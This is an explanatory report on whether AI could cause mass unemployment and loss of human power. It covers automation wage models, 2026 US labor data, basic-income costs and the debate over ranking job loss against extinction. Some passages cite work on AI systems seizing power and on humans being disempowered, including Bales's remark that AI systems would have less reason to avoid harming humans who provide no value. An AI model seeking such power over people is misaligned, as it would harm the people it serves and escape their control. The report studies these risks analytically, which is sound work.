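# Mass unemployment from AI and the loss of human power

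## The dispute and its terms

Technological unemployment is the loss of paid work to machines. The worry is old. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed knitting frames in the early nineteenth century, and the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930. Artificial intelligence has brought the worry back in a stronger form, because several companies now aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a technology that could replace people in any kind of work. According to Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, Anthropic, has warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent.

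People who agree that AI will exceed that forecast and end up doing most jobs can still disagree about nearly all the consequences.

One of them sees a windfall. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below what a person needs to stay alive, and they expect most people to end up far richer all the same. Wages are only one kind of income, they point out. People also live on investments, rents and pensions, and an economy run by machines would have much more of all that to hand out. (They are not neutral observers: they say their goal is to bring this future about as soon as possible, and the essay closes with an advertisement for software engineers.)

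The other side sees mass unemployment as the start of a loss of human control. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies that get their income from AI will lose their incentive to invest in people, since people will no longer bring them taxes or profits. They base this on the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and has little need to tax its people's work.

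Both sides use resource-rich countries as examples. Barnett and his co-authors cite Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and the few citizens receive generous state benefits. The Intelligence Curse cites the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has trillions of dollars of minerals in the ground while most of its people live in extreme poverty. The dispute is roughly over whether humanity would end up in the position of Qatar's citizens or of Congo's.

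A second pessimistic argument, made in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they cannot run without human labor and thought. The paper argues that replacing people with AI would therefore weaken human influence, even if no AI system ever seized power. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one of these systems to spread to the others until people can no longer reverse the process.

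### What the words mean

In this report, "mass unemployment" means that a large part of the workforce spends years either without work or in work that pays too little to live on. This definition is slightly wider than the one in official statistics. It includes low-paid work because a market can, in principle, provide everyone with a job that pays next to nothing.

Having no job is also not a harm in itself. In an introduction to the policy writer Matt Bruenig's essay *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig 2026), his editor remarks that most Americans do not have a job at any given time. They are children, or old, or looking after someone. The harm depends on whether people without jobs have another source of income, and on who controls it.

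The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. Kulveit and his co-authors put it at around 60% of output in the United States and describe it as stable for over a century. The share can collapse without anyone's pay falling. In an economy that produces 100 units and pays 60 of them in wages, the labor share is 60%. If machines raise output to 1,000 and wages stay at 60, the share drops to 6%, but every worker can still buy what they bought before. Optimists emphasize that workers are no poorer, while pessimists worry about who controls the other 940 units.

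Bargaining power is what a group can get from others because it can withhold or threaten something they need. Drago and Laine give the example of technology companies that do their programmers' laundry. The companies pay for this because the programmers could leave for a competitor, not because clean shirts multiply revenue. They think citizens have a similar power through their votes and through the output that states tax. A person can have a high income but very little bargaining power, for example if they receive a large allowance that the payer could stop tomorrow without losing anything.

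Disempowerment is the hardest of these terms, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from using "power" in two senses. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes power-over, the ability to get someone to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself. Power over people does not always disempower them. The philosopher Adam Bales gives the example, taken from the philosopher Amy Allen, of a good basketball coach whose team consents to the training regime. When power-over is illegitimate, he calls it domination, and one party's gain is then always another's loss. With power-to, several people can gain at once. A researcher who cures a cancer may become rich, and the patients also become able to do more.

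If AI systems gain power, humans need not lose it, because the power in question is mostly power-to, the ability to do things, and there is no fixed stock of that. Bales does identify ways humans could still lose power. Some resources are limited, so one party's acquiring land or raw materials can leave less for the rest. And whoever has great power to do things can use it to rule other people, or to remake the world in a way that is bad for them.

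Besides domination, Bales names two more forms the loss could take. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement means that humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power on purpose, not about job loss, and he is fairly skeptical that they would seek power without limit. But his distinctions apply well to job loss too. A family living comfortably on a state dividend from AI companies might have more power to do as it likes than any family today, but no say in what the machine economy is for. Barnett and his co-authors write mostly about the comfort, and Kulveit and his co-authors about the lack of a say, so both groups could be right about the same family.

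Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose economic influence. In absolute disempowerment, they lose that influence and also struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is roughly Bales's disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and absolute disempowerment involves both.

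Bales also observes that AI systems would have a reason to control human labor only while they could still use it. Very capable systems could do everything better themselves, so they would have little to gain by ruling people. But he adds in a footnote that if humans provide nothing of value, AI systems have one less incentive to avoid harming them.

### Three claims under one label

A champagne problem is a problem that arises only because something has gone very well. In this debate the phrase is an informal label with no particular author, and people use it for at least three claims. The claims need different evidence, and two of them are hard to reconcile.

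The mildest view is that the jobs will come back. The pseudonymous blogger Polemic Paine points out in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment* (2026) that about nine in ten workers in the United States farmed in 1790 and under 2% do today, yet the farmers' descendants found other work. Joel Mokyr, the economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, said on the day of the award that his main concern was a scarcity of labor, not of jobs (reported in The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of ‘White-Collar Bloodbath’?*, 2025). In his talk *Human life in a post AGI world*, the economist Tyler Cowen said he expects more leisure and no mass unemployment, because many jobs still require humans.

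The record of two centuries of rising wages deserves weight, but it comes from machines that took over only some tasks. Barnett acknowledges this record in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, but argues that a technology able to replace workers in every task may not follow the pattern. One partial answer is that some goods include a human being as part of the product. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers the possibility that people may keep paying to hear a human play the piano after robots play it equally well. How much of an economy such goods could support is an open question.

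Another position is that jobs will not return but the wealth can be shared. Bruenig is its plainest advocate, although he does not forecast permanent joblessness. He thinks taxes, universal benefits and social ownership would deal with the distributive effects of AI however much unemployment it causes, because they already support the many people who cannot work. His editor agrees but adds that whether we will use these tools "is another matter entirely." A commenter on the LessWrong post *Labor participation is an alignment risk* put the claim more bluntly: "If the pie is bigger, the only possible problem is bad politics."

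Drago and Laine argue that politics would go bad *because* people had stopped being useful. If they are right, the politics cannot be treated as a separate problem that a sensible electorate will solve. Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to Democratic presidents, has a different objection. He sees universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test, as accepting permanent joblessness when governments should be fighting it. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) wants full employment to be the goal.

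Many people who worry about AI killing everyone claim that unemployment is minor beside extinction, and that we will face it only if AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend) succeeds. *Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?*, a question-and-answer page on AI safety, grants that the transition could be brutal but suggests that, if AGI does not wipe out humanity, a post-scarcity economy might soon remove the need to work for a living. In *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks that by the time AI can do everything low-skill workers do, its wilder effects could already be the bigger concern.

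In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, denies that there are two issues to rank. She finds it implausible that humans would be unemployable yet still hold their own at political strategy and persuasion, because whatever outperformed them at work would outperform them at those as well. She concedes that if people lost *only* their jobs, the result would be massive upheaval and probably not extinction. Her argument therefore depends on AI surpassing humans at all of these skills together, which seems likely for very general AI and much less likely for systems that are good at office work and little else.

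An aligned system does what somebody wants, so even if alignment succeeds, it matters a great deal who that somebody is. *Alignment is not all you need* supposes that the technical problem is solved and argues that whoever controls the systems would then control most of the world's productive capacity. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that even great abundance will be finite, so people will still have something to fight over.

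### The feared slide in five links

Put together, the pessimists' case is a chain:

1. Human work loses value. AI does enough tasks better or more cheaply that most people cannot earn a living. Wages and employment figures bear on this directly, and a leading article from May 2026, Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, found no evidence yet of AI destroying many jobs. It did note a dearth of openings for new graduates, and it allowed that humans could eventually go the way of horses in the age of the car.

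2. Income comes to depend on politics. People without wages live on what they own or on what the state pays them. Benefits depend on governments, and so, less obviously, does property, which is worth having only while someone enforces the owner's claim. How widely people hold assets before the change makes a large difference here.

3. People lose leverage. A strike by workers whom nobody needs costs nobody anything. They would keep their votes and their numbers, so the strength of this link depends on how much of ordinary people's political weight ever came from being useful. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks most of it did. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said in 2025 in an interview with Rob Wiblin.

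4. Those in power stop serving them. This does not follow automatically from lost leverage, since governments can look after people who have no hold over them, out of habit, law or conviction. States that live on oil have treated their citizens in very different ways, which gives researchers something to compare.

5. The loss becomes permanent, and possibly fatal. Bad governments of the past still ran on people, and Kulveit and his co-authors believe that this eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. A state that ran on machines might have no such limit. Duvenaud admits that this part of the story is fuzzy. He told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting some small rent forever.

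This is a slippery-slope argument. Such arguments can be sound, but they depend on every link holding, and each uncertain link makes the conclusion less likely. If each of the five links here had an 80% chance of holding once the one before it had held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. At 50% per link, it would hold about 3% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A reader who finds every step fairly plausible should therefore still be well short of confident about the conclusion.

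Two things complicate the calculation. One cause might drive several links in the chain. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers might use the profits to lobby against the taxes that would support them. Later links could also happen without the earlier ones. A government with cheap armed drones might stop fearing its citizens while most of them still had jobs, and Grace notes that extinction could happen without unemployment coming first.

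The optimists reject different links in the chain. Someone who expects jobs to return rejects the first. Bruenig can accept that many people will live on public money and still deny that governments will necessarily stop paying it. Those who put alignment first may accept most of the chain but expect a misaligned AI to cause the loss of human power sooner.

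## How AI could reduce the value of human work

For two centuries, machines that took over part of a job have usually made the rest of it more valuable. A bookkeeper with a spreadsheet spends less time adding up columns and more time giving advice, which clients pay more for. Workers benefit in this way only while some of the job is left for them. The pessimists' argument begins with what happens to pay when machines can do nearly all of it.

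*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents an economic model of this process. The model divides human work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by how much computing power a machine would need for each. As technology improves, machines move up the ranking. Only people can do a task until machines reach it, and then either can. The economy needs all the tasks, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

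Automation pushes wages both up and down. Machines do some tasks cheaply, so people concentrate on the rest and output per worker rises. But the people who used to do the automated tasks also crowd into the remaining ones, where each extra worker adds less. At first the productivity gain has the larger effect and wages rise, but later the crowding outweighs it and wages fall.

The turning point depends on how much machinery there is. Write Φ for the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K for the amount of machinery and L for the amount of labor, in units that make one unit of either equally good at an automated task. Workers earn more than machines as long as

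K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

A unit of labor earns more than a unit of machinery only when there is enough machinery to do all the tasks that machines can do. If machines can do half of all tasks, this takes more than one unit of machinery per unit of labor. At 90% it takes more than nine units, and at 99% more than ninety-nine. With less machinery, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone, so some people do work that a machine does equally well. Competition then pulls everyone's pay down to what a machine earns.

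Korinek and Suh use moderate dependence between tasks in one of their examples (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). With that elasticity and one unit of machinery per unit of labor, the wage is ((1 − Φ) / (Φ² + (1 − Φ)²))², where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do and the wage without automation is 1. The wage rises to about 1.46 when machines can do 29% of tasks and falls back to 1 when they can do half. In another of their examples, machinery is ten times as plentiful and tasks depend on one another more strongly. Wages rise steeply until machines can do roughly 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Workers in that economy would have had years of raises before the crash, so a long record of rising wages is weaker evidence about future wages than it looks.

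### When wages recover

Those examples hold the stock of machinery fixed. In practice, automation makes machinery more profitable, so people build more of it, and labor becomes scarcer again relative to machinery. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
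|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The human-only share shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | They rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly learn most tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

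With the values Korinek and Suh chose, a collapse leaves the wage at a little over a third of its starting level. In the AGI scenarios it stays there while the economy grows 18% a year. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20 and 5 years come from a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, and nobody has measured how quickly machines are taking over tasks of this kind. The model also has a single representative household that owns all the machinery, so nobody in it is left without income when wages collapse.

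For wages to recover, some tasks must stay with people. Korinek and Suh point out that human brains have finite computing capacity, which is a good reason to doubt that any task is permanently beyond machines. The work left to people would then have to be tasks that society *chooses* to keep for them, such as judging or preaching. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. Slowing automation could also raise pay a good deal, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output.

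Machinery also has to build up faster than the human tasks disappear. With the paper's numbers, wages grow in the long run if the human-only share of tasks shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9%. Automation slower than that holds back productivity, and faster automation crowds the workers. Between 9% and 18%, wages keep growing but output grows faster, so the labor share dwindles towards zero. (The paper has the share going to one in this range. That looks like a slip, because it contradicts the growth rates given beside it.)

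Finally, recovery requires that no essential resource be in fixed supply. Korinek and Suh rerun the business-as-usual scenario with a fixed resource, such as minerals, that accounts for 10% of production. Wages now peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than machinery, even though some tasks always remain for people. This weakens the case for optimism because it doesn't require AGI. However, the simulation assumes that general technology doesn't improve. Real economies have always depended on land, and wages rose anyway because people found ways to get more out of it. When Korinek and Suh let machines automate research too, the returns to all inputs rise, including labor.

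Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) follows the baseline AGI scenario. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every task. If many tasks still required humans, people would keep much more of their economic influence.

### A ceiling on pay

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that computers can do all valuable work if given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He then asks what a human worker would earn.

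A person would earn at most what it costs to have a computer do the same work. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work with $2 of computing power, an employer has no reason to pay the person much more than $2 for that hour. This is true even if the person is as skilled as they were a year earlier, when they earned $40 an hour because nobody else could do the work.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. The economy needs more and more bottleneck work to keep growing, and his possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it, and here he suggests hospitality, crafts and academic economics. He shows that computers eventually do all of the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. That work is still subject to the ceiling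 on wages, since it stays human because it pays too little to justify using computers for it.

The labor share then falls towards zero. It can be no higher than the computing power equivalent to all human workers, divided by that amount plus the computing power of all machines. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, 10^21 for all of today's computers at their peak, and as much as 10^54 for computers in the very long run. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that all the world's computers currently match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Computing power would have to double about 16 to 23 times to equal that of eight billion people. The comparison is crude, because computers already do some kinds of work with far fewer operations than a brain would use. But it suggests that reaching Restrepo's end state would require building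 many more computers as well as clever software.

He also argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. If some workers set up a zone without AI, they could produce what they produced before, so if they choose to work in the AI economy instead, it must be paying them at least that much. Individual workers could still lose badly. If algorithms limit automation, pay for a given skill drops suddenly once computers can do the last task that required it, whereas the change is gradual if the limit is computing power.

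Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources. People in the AI-free zone need land and energy, and they would have to outbid data centers for them. He thinks the problem is limited because AGI would help expand the supply of both. I would add that today's workers earn much of their pay by working with machinery that somebody else owns, and they could not take it into the zone.

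### What comparative advantage promises

Many economists would object that people can always find work, however good machines become, because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up less than the other would, even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an hour of computer time can produce either $100 worth of medical research or ten legal letters. A person can write one letter an hour and can't do the research. The computer writes letters ten times faster, but each one takes up time that could have produced $10 worth of research. A firm will therefore pay a person up to $10 for a letter and use the computer for research. People keep the work in which machines have the smallest advantage over them.

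Now suppose the number of computers grows until they have done the most valuable research and another hour of it brings in only $1. A letter from the computer costs ten cents, so the person can earn at most ten cents an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in letters, and still has a job. The principle shows that both sides gain from trading but not how much they gain, so, as Barnett puts it, it is fully compatible with wages too low to buy food.

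So the objection refutes the claim that people will have nothing to do, but not the claim that their pay will be too low to live on. The outcome depends on whether computer time stays valuable as it becomes plentiful. In Restrepo's model it does, because nothing else is scarce and more computing power always produces proportionally more output, but Barnett thinks land and energy will eventually run short.

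Barnett's argument uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labor, capital and land. If land accounts for 10% of production, doubling both capital and the number of workers (human and artificial) lowers wages by about 7%, because each worker has half as much land. Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett expects it may do so for many years after AGI arrives. But he thinks technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages fall. When all workers are human, starvation limits how far wages can fall, because having fewer workers raises the survivors' pay. AI systems need only energy and hardware, and they could keep working for less than a person needs to buy food.

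Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These figures are his informed judgment, not results of the model, and they already allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them. The physical limits are a much better reason to expect such a fall eventually than to expect it by either date, since a century of ordinary growth would not come close to reaching them. The case for a crash by 2045 depends more on AI workers multiplying faster than the railroads, factories and other equipment they need. Barnett calls this plausible but says that faster innovation could outweigh it.

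### Jobs, wages and the labor share

Just as the labor share can collapse without anyone's pay falling, it can collapse without anyone losing a job.

Workers can lose their leverage even while employment stays high. In a hypothetical country, computers run the farms, power stations and laboratories, and people work in restaurants and theaters. Unemployment is 4% and wages buy as much as they do today, while total output is a hundred times larger. If all the workers went on strike, the country would lose some restaurant meals and concerts, but the power would stay on. Restrepo makes this point at the end of his paper, where he says that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI world nobody would miss us. A low unemployment rate therefore can't rule out the political trouble that pessimists expect.

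Labor's share of income could stay healthy while most workers face hardship, because it doesn't show how earnings are divided among workers. In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh let workers differ in how easily machines can replace them. A shrinking group of superstars then earns more and more, while the labor of most workers loses its value.

### The labor market at the end of 2026

There is no mass unemployment in the United States. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects official figures, puts the unemployment rate at 4.0% for November and the share of adults in work at 59.3%. Unemployment had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026).

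Hiring looks weaker. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and that revisions removed another 78,000 from the two previous months. It is too early to blame AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation. WPXI's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026), published just before the November figures, reported that some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because there are fewer immigrants and many baby boomers are retiring.

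For now, AI is also creating jobs because data centers have to be built. WPXI reported that construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories added 101,000 in 2026 through October, after both cut jobs in 2025, and attributed the gains partly to the AI building boom. These jobs last only as long as the building does. Samuel Tombs of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics expected job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in early 2027, partly because companies would use more AI. Hourly pay in November was 3.0% higher than a year before, which would be the smallest annual rise in nearly six years.

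National totals could hide trouble in particular groups. The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), a Stanford study of records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, and compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

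Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its old level instead of 110%), up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied grew by about 6%. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. Base pay has hardly been affected.

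The decline in employment is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. This distinction comes from Anthropic's data on how people use its model, Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at the textbook knowledge graduates bring to a job, but worse at what people learn from years of working.

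Critics have offered other causes for the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Remote work is another possible cause. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and a firm with remote staff may find beginners harder to train and hire fewer of them, with or without AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested this using Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work by occupation, and the gap persisted. It also persisted when they left out technology firms and when they accounted for exposure to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

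The Stanford team lists other weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. Education may be the real explanation, or AI may be causing the gap by replacing the sort of knowledge that people get from college. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They decline to call the result a causal estimate. However, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

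AI probably explains part of the gap, since the losses are largest where people use AI as a substitute for their own work, but no one knows how much.

Drago and Laine expect this to be the start of "pyramid replacement". Firms first hire fewer junior staff, whose work is easiest to hand to AI, and then automate upward through the ranks until few people are left at the top. The Stanford data fit the first stage but show no sign yet of the next, because experienced workers in the same occupations have kept their jobs. If experience is hard for AI to copy, the process could stall there, although firms would then have to find experienced workers after years of not training any.

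This evidence cannot settle which economic model is right. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise in the early years whether or not a collapse follows. Low unemployment in 2026 is strong evidence against predictions of disaster by that year, but only weak evidence against predictions of disaster in 2035.

### Three camps of forecasters

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sorts forecasters of AI's effect on work into the alarmed, the patient and the excited.

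The alarmed camp expects AI to replace a large portion of white-collar workers over roughly the next decade. One member, Amodei, would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the lost ones. A report from Senator Bernie Sanders' office warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Members of this camp point out that earlier machines spread over decades and left workers with obvious other jobs to move into, while AI is improving quickly in many fields at once. Their view also has precedents, such as the sharp fall in hand-weaving employment and wages after the mechanized loom spread in the early nineteenth century.

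Some people think the change will take several decades or longer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity. Factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity because they had to redesign their floors around it. AI systems also still make things up, and even if a system is right 99% of the time, someone may have to check all of its work to find the errors.

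People who disagree about how capable AI is can each cite test results. On OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of work tasks that take professionals seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's answers at least as good as a human's 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects that take people several days, the best system completed 4.17% to a human standard. Both figures date from around March 2026, and newer models have come out since, so neither measures what AI can do now. But the contrast helps explain how informed people could disagree about the same systems, since a system can do well on clearly specified assignments and still fail to deliver most finished projects.

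Optimists believe that AI will create more work than it destroys. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will." The economist David Autor is more cautious, saying that a good outcome is possible if society uses AI well. When a service becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employment grows. They can also spend any savings on things they want from other people, such as therapy or restaurant meals. Tawil cites a study in which Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%. The result is encouraging, but expanding firms are also the most likely to buy machines, and some of their new jobs may have displaced jobs at competing firms. The decline of farm work shows that cheaper production doesn't always increase employment, since people only want so much food.

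The camps disagree mostly about quantities that appear in Korinek and Suh's model. The patient expect machines to take over tasks slowly enough for capital and workers to adjust. The excited expect a long tail of tasks that people keep, or want other people to do. The alarmed expect machines to take over tasks quickly and leave few for people. Tawil notes that the camps could also be right one after another. Slow adoption might prove the patient right for years, until a research breakthrough removed the obstacles and the fears of the alarmed quickly came true.

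## The case that job loss is a problem of sharing wealth

Production can grow while wages fall. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages collapse while the economy doubles about every four years. Machines grow more food and build more houses than before, and somebody receives the income that employers used to pay as wages. On the champagne view, the remaining task is to get some of that income to people who no longer have a paycheck.

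A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *In praise of job destruction*, goes further than most. If AI replaced literally all human jobs, the author writes, "That would be amazing." The reasoning is that demand for human work could disappear only if machines had already satisfied every desire such work could serve. That doesn't follow. Labor can also lose its value because a machine does the same thing for ten cents, and a person with no income may then want a great deal and get none of it. (The author doesn't expect AI to take every job anyway.)

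A more modest claim, and one harder to dismiss, is that machines able to replace most workers would have to be very productive, so the money to compensate people would arrive at about the time they needed it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that if AI changed everything, there would also be an enormous amount to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a lot.

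### What a payment would cost

Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, children included, would cost about $4.1 trillion. That is close to 14% of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. American governments at all levels now collect about a quarter of output in taxes. Raising taxes to cover the full cost would bring that to around 40%, still less than France or Denmark collects. The net cost would be smaller than $4.1 trillion, because many people with good incomes would pay the money back in tax.

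But $12,000 is less than the official poverty line for someone living alone, so it wouldn't replace a wage. A richer economy could pay much more. If output doubled, a fifth of it would give each person about $35,000, or about $141,000 for a family of four. The table shows the yearly payment per person for economies of different sizes, assuming that population and prices stay the same and that the taxes don't slow growth.

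| Size of the US economy | 5% paid out | 10% paid out | 20% paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 trillion (about today's) | $4,400 | $8,800 | $17,600 |
| $60 trillion | $8,800 | $17,600 | $35,300 |
| $300 trillion | $44,000 | $88,000 | $176,000 |

Lawmakers would have to set the payment as a share of output. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a fixed sum would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy. In an economy ten times today's size, $12,000 per person would be 1.4% of output. The paper also notes that an equal payment to everyone does not change the dollar gaps between people's incomes. Only the taxes that fund the payment can narrow those gaps.

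A government also has to get the money before it can hand it out. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models how productive AI must become, at the tasks machines can already do, before the public's share of the income from AI can fund a payment worth 11% of GDP. AI has to be five to seven times as productive as today's automation if the American public captures roughly 15% of that income, or about 3.2 times as productive if it captures a third. By the same formula, the $12,000 payment would require AI to be about six and a half times as productive at the public's current share, and a little under four times at a third.

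The model assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people, which makes it a harsh test in that respect. It doesn't predict when AI will pass the threshold, and Nayebi warns that AI benchmark results do not directly measure economic productivity. In the model, collecting a larger share can substitute for a lot of technical progress, but nationalizing AI companies outright adds less, especially if running AI safely turns out to be expensive. Besides taxing, governments can collect money from investments they own, as Singapore and Abu Dhabi do.

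### Why voters might get the money

If AI took most people's jobs, the people who lost them would be a majority of the electorate. Politicians would probably react long before that. Free Systems cites estimates that each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one percentage point, so a two-point rise would have been enough to change the winner in 2024. Those estimates come from ordinary recessions, and nobody knows how voters would behave if jobs disappeared during a boom. People also respond to what happens to their neighbors and adult children, so many voters with secure jobs might still support the unemployed.

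Governments can send people money quickly when they want to. In March 2020, Congress approved payments of $1,200 for most adults within about two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency, and the first deposits arrived in April. Output was collapsing then, whereas an AI boom could raise government revenue while it put people out of work. The usual objection that a basic income discourages work would also matter much less if machines could do the work.

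Many people already own some of the capital that would gain value from automation. About two thirds of American households own their homes, and pension funds hold shares on behalf of millions of workers.

The evidence from 2020 shows that the administrative problem is manageable, but little more. Congress borrowed money to support people whom employers wanted back within months, which is a different decision from permanently paying people whom nobody expects to hire again.

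Ownership would help some groups much more than others. A commenter on *In praise of job destruction* observes that skills are spread fairly evenly while financial wealth is concentrated at the top, so jobs are the main way people born without wealth get a share of what the economy produces. A family with a paid-off house saves on rent but still needs income for groceries. A pension fund may protect a 60-year-old worker, but a 22-year-old graduate has little or no pension, and the Stanford payroll data suggest that people of that age are the first to have trouble getting hired.

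### Surviving to have the problem

*Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?* explains why its writers focus on extinction rather than job loss: a superintelligence that could outcompete many people for jobs might also be able to kill everyone. The writer Tomas Pueyo also puts survival before jobs in *When AI Takes Our Jobs*: "If we survive superintelligence, we might lose our jobs."

Jones offers a way to quantify the comparison. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States and more than eight years of the $12,000 payment. Jones uses this reasoning to argue for much more spending on AI safety. It also strengthens the argument from priorities, because even someone who thinks AI has only a small chance of killing everyone should be willing to give up a lot of money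 to avoid that risk.

Unemployment may also be fairly easy to fix for people who survive the arrival of such AI. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *In defense of technological unemployment as the main AI*, one participant argues that if humans had enough control to make AI respect property, they could probably make it respect other laws too, including one that gives poor people public assistance. Another says that as long as states stay sovereign, people can "just" pass a wealth tax. Both replies assume that such a law exists and stays in force, but an AI system that obeyed the law would also obey its repeal.

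The argument from priorities shows only that extinction is worse than unemployment, which hardly anyone denies. Unemployment could still be a severe problem, and a society that survived might not solve it. The argument also assumes that AI able to take most jobs would be dangerous enough to kill us. Holden Karnofsky finds that plausible because he doubts that decades will pass between AI replacing low-skilled workers and AI replacing everyone else. But if AI became very good at office work and little else, people could face years of unemployment with no great risk of extinction, and the fact that extinction is worse would give them no reason to worry less about unemployment.

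How much worse one outcome is than the other also depends on what people value. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion considers a permanent "techno-feudalism", in which most humans lose their freedom, only slightly better than everyone dying. Someone with those values would have little reason to treat one danger as far more important than the other.

AISafety.info's later answer to the same question, *What about technological unemployment from AI?*, leaves out the sentence about concentrating on extinction. It also suggests windfall clauses, which are commitments by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits.

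### Need without the windfall

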